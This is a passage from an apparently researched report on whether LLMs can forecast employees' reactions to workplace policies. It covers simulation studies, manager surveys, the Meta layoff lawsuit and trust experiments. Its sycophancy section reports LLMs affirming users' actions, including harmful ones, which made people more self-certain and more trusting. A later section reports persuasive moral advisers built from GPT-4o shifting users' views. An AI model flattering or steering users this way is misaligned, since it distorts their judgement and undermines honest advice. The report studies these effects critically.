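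The LLMs' answers often led to the same conclusions as the people's. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine experiments, and the smallest reproduced three. These results are respectable because Zhang and colleagues required a stricter level of statistical significance than the human replications had used.

The second question was whether the models' answers had the same distribution as people's, and none of the 11 models matched it. In one experiment, participants chose how much of a high-profit product to stock before they knew the demand. People's orders varied widely, but even the strongest models kept choosing the same few quantities. For Llama 3.3 70B, a mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance between its answers and people's in four of the nine experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues,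 2026) cites several other comparisons in which LLMs' answers varied less than people's.

The models also did worse in experiments where several participants interacted. In one of these, customers decide in turn whether to buy a product of unknown quality, and earlier purchases lengthen the wait. If some customers know the quality, a long wait suggests the product is good and a short wait suggests it is bad. No model drew both inferences. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchases at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 11.7%, but it never treated a long wait as a good sign. DeepSeek V3's purchases after a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but it still bought almost every time when the wait was short.

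Employees make similar inferences about each other. If nobody in a team has asked for an exception to the attendance rule, a carer may conclude that asking would harm her career. A simulated workforce that missed this could predict many requests when the real firm would receive none. Mistakes can also spread from one simulated person to another. In the queue experiment, some of the smaller models played informed customers so badly that their purchases no longer showed whether the product was good, which would have misled even a perfect observer.

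Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning first often brought its average closer to people's, but did little to improve the spread and made the match worse in some experiments. Changing the settings that control randomness worked better, reducing the Wasserstein distance for a mid-sized Qwen model by between 12% and 76%. However, the best settings differed between experiments, and they found them by comparing the output with human data, which a leader with a new policy does not have.

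There is also no particular reason to expect extra randomness to give the high distress scores to the right people. It could turn a uniform score of 2.45 into a realistic-looking range, but if the high scores were scattered across the whole staff, the leader would still learn nothing about carers.

### Whether a simulated person resembles the real one

Vaid and Whillans propose a replica of each employee, which is more ambitious than predicting the distribution of reactions across employees. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar with chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, who rarely have time for researchers' questionnaires.

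Garzon-Vico and colleagues collected interviews, press coverage and annual report messages for 25 executives. Software scored these texts from 0 to 10 on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then used an OpenAI model to create four simulated versions of each executive. One was based on demographic details, one on the texts, one on demographic details and the moral scores, and one on the texts and the moral scores. Each version answered a standard questionnaire about the same five concerns.

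The version with demographic details and scores followed its intended profile best. Its questionnaire results correlated with the scores in the prompt at 0.60 to 0.67 for four of the concerns, but at only 0.18 for authority. The versions without scores showed little consistent agreement. Combining the scores with the texts worked less well than leaving the texts out, and the correlation for fairness fell from 0.64 to 0.35.

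This test is partly circular, because the prompt specified which scores the LLM should act on. The real executives never filled in the questionnaire, so nobody knows whether the software estimated their values correctly. Still, the result suggests that more data about a person can make a simulation follow a measured profile less closely. Vaid and Whillans's system could have the same problem if calendars and messages outweighed an employee's questionnaire scores.

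Garzon-Vico and colleagues then used the version that had done best to simulate 181 executives, and gave them six dilemmas about killing one person to save several others. They compared the answers with those of 307 people from an earlier study. People who were more concerned about harm were clearly less willing to accept the killing, but this link was weak or absent among the simulated executives. Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggest that real executives may reason in this detached way. But the 307 people were not executives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the job from the failings of the LLM.

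There is stronger evidence that LLMs can imitate individuals when they have rich information about them. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and had an LLM answer a general social survey as each person would. The LLM matched people's original answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is a good result, but predicting someone's settled opinions is easier than predicting their reaction to a rule they haven't yet lived under.

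Simulations based on demographic details do much worse. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways. One questionnaire measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The rank correlation between people's real and simulated scores was at best 0.40 for the first questionnaire and 0.22 for the second, and some versions produced negative correlations. Simulations based on employees' age, gender and income may therefore not show a leader which of them will find the attendance rule hardest.

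### How the settings change the forecast

Cummins's 252 versions differ in which model they use, its level of randomness or reasoning effort, how much it is told about each person, and whether it gets the questions together or separately. A researcher has to make each of these choices, and most of the options are easy to defend, but they gave very different results.

The actual correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 produced the closest estimate, 0.24, at a temperature of 1 (temperature is a setting that controls randomness). At 1.5, with everything else the same, its estimate was −0.18.

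Some of this variation is to be expected, because 85 people are too few to measure a correlation precisely. When Cummins split them into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed the human correlation by 0.26. But the results varied just as widely among configurations with the temperature set to zero, so random sampling by the LLM can't be the main cause. The most dependable configuration had no information about the participants, which suggests that it didn't succeed by simulating them.

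Cummins found the same problem in re-examining a well-known earlier study, in which an LLM predicted Americans' answers to questions about their demographics and politics. Cummins calculated that the relationships between answers in the study's original simulation matched those in the real data with a correlation of 0.72. When Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one configuration could have judged the method excellent or poor.

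In the other studies, too, changing the instructions changed the results. When Garzon-Vico and colleagues told the simulated executives to use one moral score at a time, greater respect for authority predicted more acceptance of the killing in all five runs, but when they told them to use all five scores together, it predicted less acceptance in four of the five runs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' stock-ordering experiments, Llama 3.3 70B ordered 9.20 units under one payment scheme and 7.93 under another. Adding one sentence that told the model to explain its reasoning changed the orders to 9.96 and 9.51, which reduced the apparent effect of the payment scheme by almost two thirds.

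A firm forecasting reactions to the attendance rule could choose among three models, three prompts, four temperatures and two levels of personal detail, which makes 72 possible forecasts. A personnel director who favoured the rule could present the calmest one without fabricating any results. An honest director might do the same by accident if she stopped adjusting the settings once the forecast looked plausible.

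Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation is for and which human data will be the benchmark, then reporting the results of all reasonable configurations. A firm that wants to pick one should choose it using half of the human data and check it against the other half. Cummins tried this on both datasets. With 85 people, the chosen configuration missed the correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. With 500 people, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A firm that tuned its simulation on a small pilot could therefore be badly misled.

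Cummins tested simulated survey answers and warns that the findings may not carry over to simulations in which agents interact over time. But those simulations add further choices, including which events occur, what the simulated employees remember and who talks to whom.

### When a simulation counts as evidence about people

Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones. The first is that the LLM must not have seen the test cases, or others like them, in training. An LLM trained on accounts of the Trip.com trial could "predict" that home working reduces resignations among women and non-managers, but this would be little evidence that it can forecast reactions to an unfamiliar policy. A firm's unpublished records of past changes make a better test.

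The second condition is that the LLM's errors don't distort the quantity of interest, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose the simulation puts the 100 carers' distress at 4.7 instead of 6.5, and the other 900 employees' at 2.2 instead of 2. The average for the whole firm is still correct, and most individual predictions are off by only 0.2. But the gap between carers and other staff, which the leader needs to know, shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.5. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate still biased the final estimate by about 30%.

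The second condition is very hard to establish without the human data that the simulation was meant to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore prefer statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with some real ones. In its simplest form,

corrected average = simulated average for everyone − (simulated average for a random sample − real average for that sample).

Suppose the simulation predicts an average distress of 3.0 across all 1,000 employees. The firm then measures distress in a random 100 of them and finds an average of 2.5, but the simulation had predicted 3.1 for the same people. The simulation was 0.6 too high for the sample, so subtracting 0.6 from 3.0 gives a corrected average of 2.4 for the firm. This method does not assume that the LLM is accurate, though any single sample can still be unrepresentative by chance.

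Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far produced only small gains. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have. In another, with 100 human answers, the gain was up to 14%, so a firm that surveyed 100 employees and simulated the rest might learn about as much as if it had surveyed 114. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten carers, and the firm would probably learn more about them by asking another 20. If the leader is using a simulation because the rule is still secret, there are no human answers to calibrate it with.

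A less demanding use of simulated employees is to suggest what to ask real ones, but false alarms are a problem even here. Hullman and colleagues report a comparison with 156 published experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. Depending on the model, the LLMs also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Simulated employees may therefore react to almost any change a leader describes, so a predicted reaction is weak evidence that real employees will react.

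Simulated employees can still help a firm prepare a survey of its real staff. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. They recommend using it to find faults in a procedure and try out new questions, but say it can't replace human evidence for claims about people. A firm could test its attendance survey this way, and might discover that it had asked about travel time but not childcare.

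## Surveys and workplace cases of managers using AI

The studies so far tested LLMs on cases researchers chose. Surveys give some idea of how much managers already rely on AI for decisions about staff, and a few workplace cases show how such systems perform in use. Nearly all of this evidence concerns judgements of individual employees, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether an LLM can judge a policy.

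### How many managers use AI for decisions about staff

The most detailed figures come from *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, by the résumé-writing website Resume Builder, which commissioned an online survey of 1,342 American managers in June 2025. About 65% said they used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of the AI users, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot and 16% on Google's Gemini. Most were therefore using general-purpose assistants, the same kind of tool that a leader might ask about a draft policy.

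Many of the survey's percentages cover only the managers who use AI for decisions about staff, about 61% of the sample. The last column of the table converts these percentages into shares of all the managers surveyed.

| Use of AI | Managers who use AI for staff decisions (%) | All managers surveyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| To determine raises | 78 | 48 |
| To determine promotions | 77 | 47 |
| To determine layoffs | 66 | 40 |
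| To determine terminations | 64 | 39 |
| AI decides without human input, often or always | 21 | 13 |

The title's "half of managers" is about right for promotions but too high for firings. Even 13% is a lot of managers, if the survey's interpretation of their answers is correct.

Law and the Workplace's legal commentary *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) opens with "If a recent survey is to be believed". That caution is reasonable. A manager who asks ChatGPT how large a raise should be and one who asks it to tidy up a paragraph justifying the raise might both say they use AI to "determine" raises. Resume Builder also restricted the survey to managers with at least an associate degree and a household income of at least $75,000, and it reports no response rate. With 1,342 people, chance would usually shift a percentage by less than three points, but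 a large sample doesn't correct the results if the people who answer use AI more than other managers do.

Of the managers who used AI to manage people, 71% trusted it to make fair and unbiased decisions about employees. Only 32% had received formal training in using it ethically for this purpose, while 43% had received informal guidance and 24% had received no training. Nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, but managers who routinely leave decisions to AI may not form the independent opinion they would need in order to disagree.

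In July 2026, the website ResumeTemplates.com surveyed 1,000 American managers who used AI at work, all at companies with more than 500 employees. According to *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off*, 59% used it to help decide layoffs, and 24% did so often or always. Two in five had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. Comparing these figures with those from the 2025 survey can't show a trend, because the two surveys sampled different kinds of managers and reported percentages of different groups.

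The survey that comes closest to covering employees' feelings is from the Predictive Index, which sells behavioural assessments to employers. It surveyed 399 managers and 208 chief executives and other business leaders in July 2026. HCAMag's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* reports that 72% of the managers said public AI tools help with conversations about people, and 44% admitted entering employees' names or performance details. A manager may find that an LLM makes it easier to tell someone about a redundancy, but the survey didn't include the people who received the news. The company's vice president for AI complained that public tools give every manager "the same generic answer". He has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it is consistent with the evidence that LLMs default to typical reactions when they have little information about the people concerned.

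The polling company Gallup, a more independent source, found that 36% of managers used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% in 2023. Among leaders, the figure rose from 17% to 51%, and among staff without managerial duties from 9% to 26%. Resume Builder's 65% is compatible with these results because it includes managers who use AI only occasionally. But Gallup's figures cover all uses of AI at work, from summarising meetings to writing code, so they don't show how often managers use it to make decisions about staff.

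### Confidence, time saved and correct answers

None of these surveys measures whether the AI was right. A manager who asks an LLM whether a promotion is fair, receives a thoughtful answer and follows it may report that the tool is useful and unbiased without ever learning how the passed-over candidates saw the decision, so she would be just as confident if the answer was bad. The surveys also can't show whether using AI made managers trust it more or whether managers who already trusted it were more likely to use it. An experiment would be needed to determine that.

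Companies' own accounts tend to measure benefits such as time saved rather than the accuracy of the AI's judgements. Salesforce, a business software company, says its Manager Agent saved managers more than 57,000 hours in its first year. The tool helps with employees' problems, performance evaluations, promotions and the analysis of survey results. Analysing survey results comes close to judging how staff feel. The hours saved don't measure the accuracy of that analysis, because a tool that summarised comments wrongly would save just as much time. A firm could check accuracy by comparing a sample of the summaries with the original comments.

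Firms may also be getting less out of these systems than managers' confidence suggests. *AI in human resource management*, a working paper by Berg and Johnston (2025) for the UN's International Labour Organization, cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy ISG of organisations with 5,000 to 50,000 workers. Fewer than half had realised business value from their investments in personnel technology. The survey measured business value rather than accuracy, and its results may be out of date because AI changes quickly.

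### Objective, data and programming

Berg and Johnston review research on AI in recruitment, pay, scheduling and performance management, and examine each system's objective, data and programming. Most of the systems they discuss are specialised software, often older than current LLMs, so the individual failures may not recur. The framework is still useful because it separates faults that need different remedies.

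A programming error can be simple. One firm was willing to hire any qualified engineer, but its software rejected an applicant from a prestigious university because his engineering degree was a Bachelor of Arts rather than a Bachelor of Science. Someone who noticed the error could correct the rule in minutes.

Berg and Johnston argue that critics of AI recruitment have concentrated on unrepresentative data, when the main difficulty is that nobody can define "the best employee" precisely enough for a computer to look for one. Some employers, for example, have judged applicants' reaction times and willingness to take risks using a game in which they inflate a digital balloon for a reward. Testing the game on a more representative group of people wouldn't show that skill with the balloon predicts good work.

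The same difficulty arises when a leader asks an AI assessor whether the four-day attendance rule is fair without saying which kind of fairness matters. A better model might find more faults in the announcement, but it would still have to guess which kind the leader meant.

### Counting words to measure a "growth mindset"

The clearest example of a badly defined objective comes from a hiring pilot that the Canadian government's Treasury Board began in 2024. The board wanted AI to make hiring faster, fairer and less biased. The objective was to find candidates with a "growth mindset", roughly the belief that one can improve through effort.

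Berg and Johnston reconstructed the system's method from the patent documents of the Toronto start-up that supplied it. Candidates answered recorded questions that the designers had written to draw out certain words. Software transcribed the answers and compared them with a list of words associated with a growth mindset, such as "growth", "development" and "learning". The more often candidates used these words, the higher the system rated their growth mindset. It could score a sentence, an answer or the whole interview, and the scores informed the hiring decision.

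If the system only counted words, a candidate who said "I have no interest in learning or development" would have earned credit for "learning" and "development", while someone who described in plain language how she taught herself a new trade might have earned none. The same transcript would always get the same count, but it is doubtful that the count would be a valid measure, because people's vocabulary is only loosely connected to their disposition, and their disposition only loosely to how well they work. Berg and Johnston concede that human interviewers also infer future performance from fluent answers. They don't report how the people hired through the pilot performed, so the case shows that the method of measurement was weak, but not that it led to worse hires.

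An LLM would probably interpret the sentence about having no interest in learning correctly, but it could make a subtler version of the mistake with a policy. Suppose the firm adds a paragraph about transparency, wellbeing and respect to the attendance rule, but leaves every exception to the manager's discretion. A carer who wants to appeal is no better off, so if the LLM's fairness rating rises from 5 to 8, the added language has raised the rating without making the policy fairer.

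### Systems that firms developed with their staff

A large multinational came closer to checking an AI system's judgement. In its first recruitment pilot, the system favoured different candidates from the ones managers preferred. The developers asked managers to write down why they accepted or rejected people, and retrained the system on those reasons. After two years, the company settled on a hybrid approach with a simpler statistical method that people could explain. Berg and Johnston present this as a good use of the company's time. The disagreement was worth discovering, but the developers used the managers' opinions as the standard. Managers can be wrong about who will do well, so training a system to agree with them could preserve their mistakes.

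The British telecommunications company BT measured how staff fared under a new system for allocating jobs. Managers used to assign jobs to the technicians who repair its network. The new system gave each technician a list of suitable jobs and let them choose tasks and locations from it. BT designed the system with the technicians and made sure they understood how it worked. Berg and Johnston report a 10% improvement in productivity, and absence for mental health reasons fell by more than a third.

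A fall of that size would matter a great deal to the people concerned, but it's hard to say how much of it AI caused, because the technicians also gained control over their working day and a say in the design. Berg and Johnston mention no comparison group. The system recommended jobs and did not assess whether the new arrangement was fair or predict how the technicians would feel, so its success is little evidence of how well an AI assessor would forecast such things. The case does show that a firm can measure an emotional effect without asking an LLM to guess it.

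Many evaluations of policies leave out how staff were affected. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Massachusetts used an algorithm to send nursing staff to care homes with shortages, and the number of staff per resident rose. Berg and Johnston point out that the account of this success didn't mention the effect on the nurses. A leader who relied on that account could conclude that the policy worked well without knowing whether the nurses were exhausted.

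### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, according to Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, 26 current and former employees sued, alleging that the company's rule for choosing whom to dismiss unlawfully targeted people who had taken protected leave, were pregnant or had disabilities.

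The complaint quoted in ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers* alleges that Meta used several AI systems to "score, rank and select employees" for dismissal. The systems allegedly drew on records of employees' keystrokes and use of AI tools, and on performance rankings produced partly by algorithms. MyJoyOnline's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* reports that Meta denies wrongdoing and says people made the decisions.

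The alleged method could disadvantage people on leave. For example, two employees might each complete ten tasks a month, but one is on medical leave for three months out of six. Ranking them by total output would put that employee far below the other, with 30 tasks against 60, although they work at the same rate. Dividing by months worked would give both a score of 10. The rule "dismiss those with the lowest output" looks neutral, and an AI assessor given only this rule might miss the problem unless it asked how the firm treats absence. No one has established that Meta calculated its scores this way.

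Four days after the employees sued, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he found they had raised "serious questions" about the merits but had not shown irreparable harm, since money could make up for most of their losses. He was more concerned about four employees whose visas depended on their jobs, and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected them.

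The employees' prospects looked worse by 24 August. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick thought them unlikely to win a preliminary injunction, which would have temporarily preserved their jobs and benefits. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims were better suited to private arbitration, where they could seek an independent audit of the layoffs. Neither these remarks nor his earlier one was a finding on whether AI had chosen who was laid off.

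The Meta case illustrates how hard it can be to establish afterwards what part AI played in a decision, so it can't be used to show that AI judged the employees unfairly. If managers approved a list ranked by software, they could truthfully say they made the decisions, while the employees could still complain that the ranking had largely determined the outcome. The same ambiguity affects managers' survey answers about whether AI decided "without human input".

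### No test of a policy forecast

The most useful field evidence would come from a firm that recorded an LLM's assessment of a policy, introduced the policy, and then compared the assessment with how employees reacted. None of these surveys or cases includes such a comparison, though a company may have made one without publishing the results.

Even a firm that keeps good records may struggle to check advice it has followed. Suppose an assessor warns that the attendance rule will distress carers, and the firm exempts them before the rule takes effect. Three months later, the carers are calm. The exemption may have prevented their distress, or they may never have been at risk. To find out, the firm would have to introduce the original rule somewhere, which it would be reluctant to do after such a warning.

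## Experiments on how far people trust AI advice

Many managers trust AI to make fair decisions about staff, but surveys can't show whether that trust helps or harms their judgement. Experimenters can test this by giving people different advice and comparing the results. They look for two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it, and a bad AI assessor does most harm to leaders who never question its advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, which can keep leaders from benefiting from a good assessor.

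### Executives' forecasts of Nvidia's share price

*Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), reports a test of AI advice on nearly 300 managers and executives. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Each participant looked at a chart of the recent share price of the chip company Nvidia, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the forecast with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

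The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and the people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while discussion had made the other group's forecasts more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is rough, because someone who copied $142.50 from ChatGPT would count as overconfident even if she felt unsure.

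The result for accuracy depends heavily on how one share's price moved in one month. If both groups had first forecast $140 on average, the ChatGPT users would have moved to $145.11 and the discussion group to $137.80. If the price then ended at $135, these averages would be wrong by $10.11 and $2.80. If it ended at $150, they would be wrong by $4.89 and $12.20, and the experiment would have shown that ChatGPT improved forecasts and discussion made them worse. Recruiting more executives wouldn't have solved this, because they would all have forecast the same share's price.

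The changes in optimism are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on the later price. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) also gives some reason to expect the same error with other shares. In that study, LLMs forecast short-term returns from past ones. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the LLMs extended recent trends too far. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow.

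The ChatGPT users also differed from the other group in two ways, since they had an AI adviser and no colleagues. A third group that reconsidered alone would have shown how much of the extra optimism came from ChatGPT. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed the executives, and that it lacked the unease a person feels when looking at a soaring price. Both explanations are plausible, but a comparison of two groups can't confirm them. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, which many current assistants can look up.

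The executives could discover their mistake a month later by looking at the share price. A leader who asks whether the four-day attendance rule is fair has no comparable outcome to check the answer against.

Experts can't easily supply the missing answer either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a single ethicist. For each case, the ethicist scored possible responses against four duties and marked the right one. The program then worked out a rule that reproduced these answers. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, but medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks.

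A leader who wrongly accepts that the attendance rule is fair may therefore never get a clear correction. Complaints from long-distance commuters would be evidence that the rule is unfair, but the leader could dismiss them as self-interested.

### Advice that agrees with the user

An assessor can also mislead a leader by approving of whatever the leader has already decided, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is in 11 LLMs and how it affects people. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, most of which now have successors.

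The researchers used 11,587 prompts. Some were general requests for advice, others were Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the rest described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto one's own work. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of the Reddit posts, and they affirmed 47% of the harmful acts.

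The rate for harmful acts counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such an answer in 1,432 of 6,560 cases, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the harmful acts. The rate for requests for advice is restricted in the same way, and the typical model took a side on 885 of 3,027. Sycophancy is still common by this measure, but the headline figures leave out many neutral answers.

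Differences in the prompts may explain the apparent conflict between this finding and the bias towards answering "no" in framing tests. The framing prompts were questions about which of two options to choose, whereas the users in this study described something they had done or were thinking of doing. A leader who writes "here is the rule I have drafted" may therefore get a friendlier answer than one who writes "should a firm adopt this rule?", though neither set of experiments tested this.

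Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in the dilemma of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an LLM for eight rounds. The table compares people who received sycophantic answers with those who received critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

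| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

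The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them, but a one-point gap after a single conversation is still large. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic advice.

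People also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model that gave them and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called the model "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view. In the second experiment, people who thought the adviser was more objective were influenced more strongly. A leader's impression that an AI assessor is impartial is therefore poor evidence of its impartiality.

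The experiments compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in results may come from critical replies making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. No one independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel vindicated. The main outcomes were intentions, which people don't always act on.

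The experiments concerned personal conflicts, so applying these results to a leader's own policy is an inference. If a leader who has spent weeks on the attendance rule asks an LLM whether it is fair, and the model affirms it, the leader may become more certain of the rule, less willing to amend it after complaints, and more inclined to consult the same model about the next policy. The mechanism would plausibly carry over, because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and replies about a policy could likewise leave out the employees' point of view.

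The effect could be weaker if several people wrote the policy, because criticism would be less personal. It could also be stronger, because a junior employee may be more reluctant to tell the chief executive that a rule is unfair than a friend would be to tell someone to apologise.

### Seeming expert and being right

Trust would be less of a problem if people could tell good moral advice from bad. In several studies, people rated moral advice or reasoning without knowing whether it came from an LLM. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduate philosophy students, including for intelligence and trustworthiness.

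In a harder test, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that people in this study rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's, including for correctness and trustworthiness. They add that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

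Their own pilot study avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared in the column after GPT-4's release. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style, and recruited lay people, MBA students and ethics experts (academics and clergy). On a 7-point scale of usefulness, ratings of Appiah's and GPT-4's advice did not differ significantly. When people had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for lay people, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for MBA students, but only the lay people's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts took part in this comparison.

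These studies measure how expert the advice seems, and even Dillion and colleagues' ratings of "correctness" are people's opinions. Suppose Appiah advised a firm to exempt carers from its attendance rule, and GPT-4o advised treating everyone the same. If 60% of readers called GPT-4o's answer more correct, that would show that they found it more convincing, not that its policy was fairer. Readers may also be responding to the writing, as Meincke and colleagues concede that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its expression together.

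Ratings may not reflect expertise at all. In Kilov and colleagues' experiments, lay assessors did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to other people's. If a leader is as impressed by an LLM's review of a policy as by a consultant's, that is good evidence that the LLM's review is well written, but weaker evidence that it is right.

### LLMs with a built-in moral theory

A persuasive adviser may also change how people judge later questions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers from GPT-4o. One argued from utilitarianism and the other from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules and duties.

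In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten of them, the harm served a greater good, so the two theories gave opposite answers. In the other ten, the harm did too little good for either theory to approve of it. Psychologists use the two sets to calculate separate scores:

utilitarian score = share of harms rejected when both theories reject them − share rejected when the theories disagree

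deontological score = share of harms rejected when the theories disagree ÷ (1 − utilitarian score).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that bring little benefit and five of the ten that bring a large benefit has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. Lyu and colleagues rescale these scores so that people typically differ by about one point.

A week later, participants discussed every dilemma with one of the advisers before judging it again. The average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 among those with the deontological adviser, and the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 among those with the utilitarian adviser. After another two weeks without further advice, these averages were 0.37 and 0.44, so more than 70% of each increase had lasted.

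Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may instead have remembered what they had decided about each case, without changing their general moral outlook.

The second experiment partly addresses this by asking participants about public policies that the advisers had never mentioned. It had 274 American participants, some of whom judged the dilemmas without an adviser. All of them then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership.

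The deontological adviser affected policy ratings indirectly. It raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less favourable to the policies. The indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the strengths of these two links, was a significant drop in agreement with ten of the 11 policies, of between 0.22 and 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, and in willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian adviser had no significant indirect effect on ratings of any policy.

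An indirect effect can differ from the total change in people's opinions because the adviser could also influence them in other ways. For example, the deontological adviser also lowered people's utilitarian scores. The second link is also only a correlation, because Lyu and colleagues could not randomly assign participants' moral outlooks as they did the advisers.

People became less favourable both to freedom of choice on abortion and to torturing terrorists, which usually have different supporters. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that deontological thinking makes people more wary of causing harm than of allowing it, so they prefer existing policies to new ones. All 11 policies in the study were new. If this explanation is right, an LLM's preference for inaction could influence even the later decisions a leader makes without consulting it.

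Asking a single question about the attendance rule would probably not have such a strong effect. In the first experiment, each participant exchanged about 49 messages with an adviser built to argue for one theory, whereas ordinary LLMs usually mix several. But *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early study of the chatbot, found that inconsistent advice can be influential too.

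### Who shows automation bias

Participants in many of these experiments had little reason to check the advice carefully, so the results may exaggerate how readily people defer to AI at work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of AI systems that help people analyse data. They counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

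Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, on matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. They had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Two others had participants with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their usual work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no automation bias had also given experts realistic tasks. (The first three groups add up to ten, not nine, so the review's counts are slightly off.)

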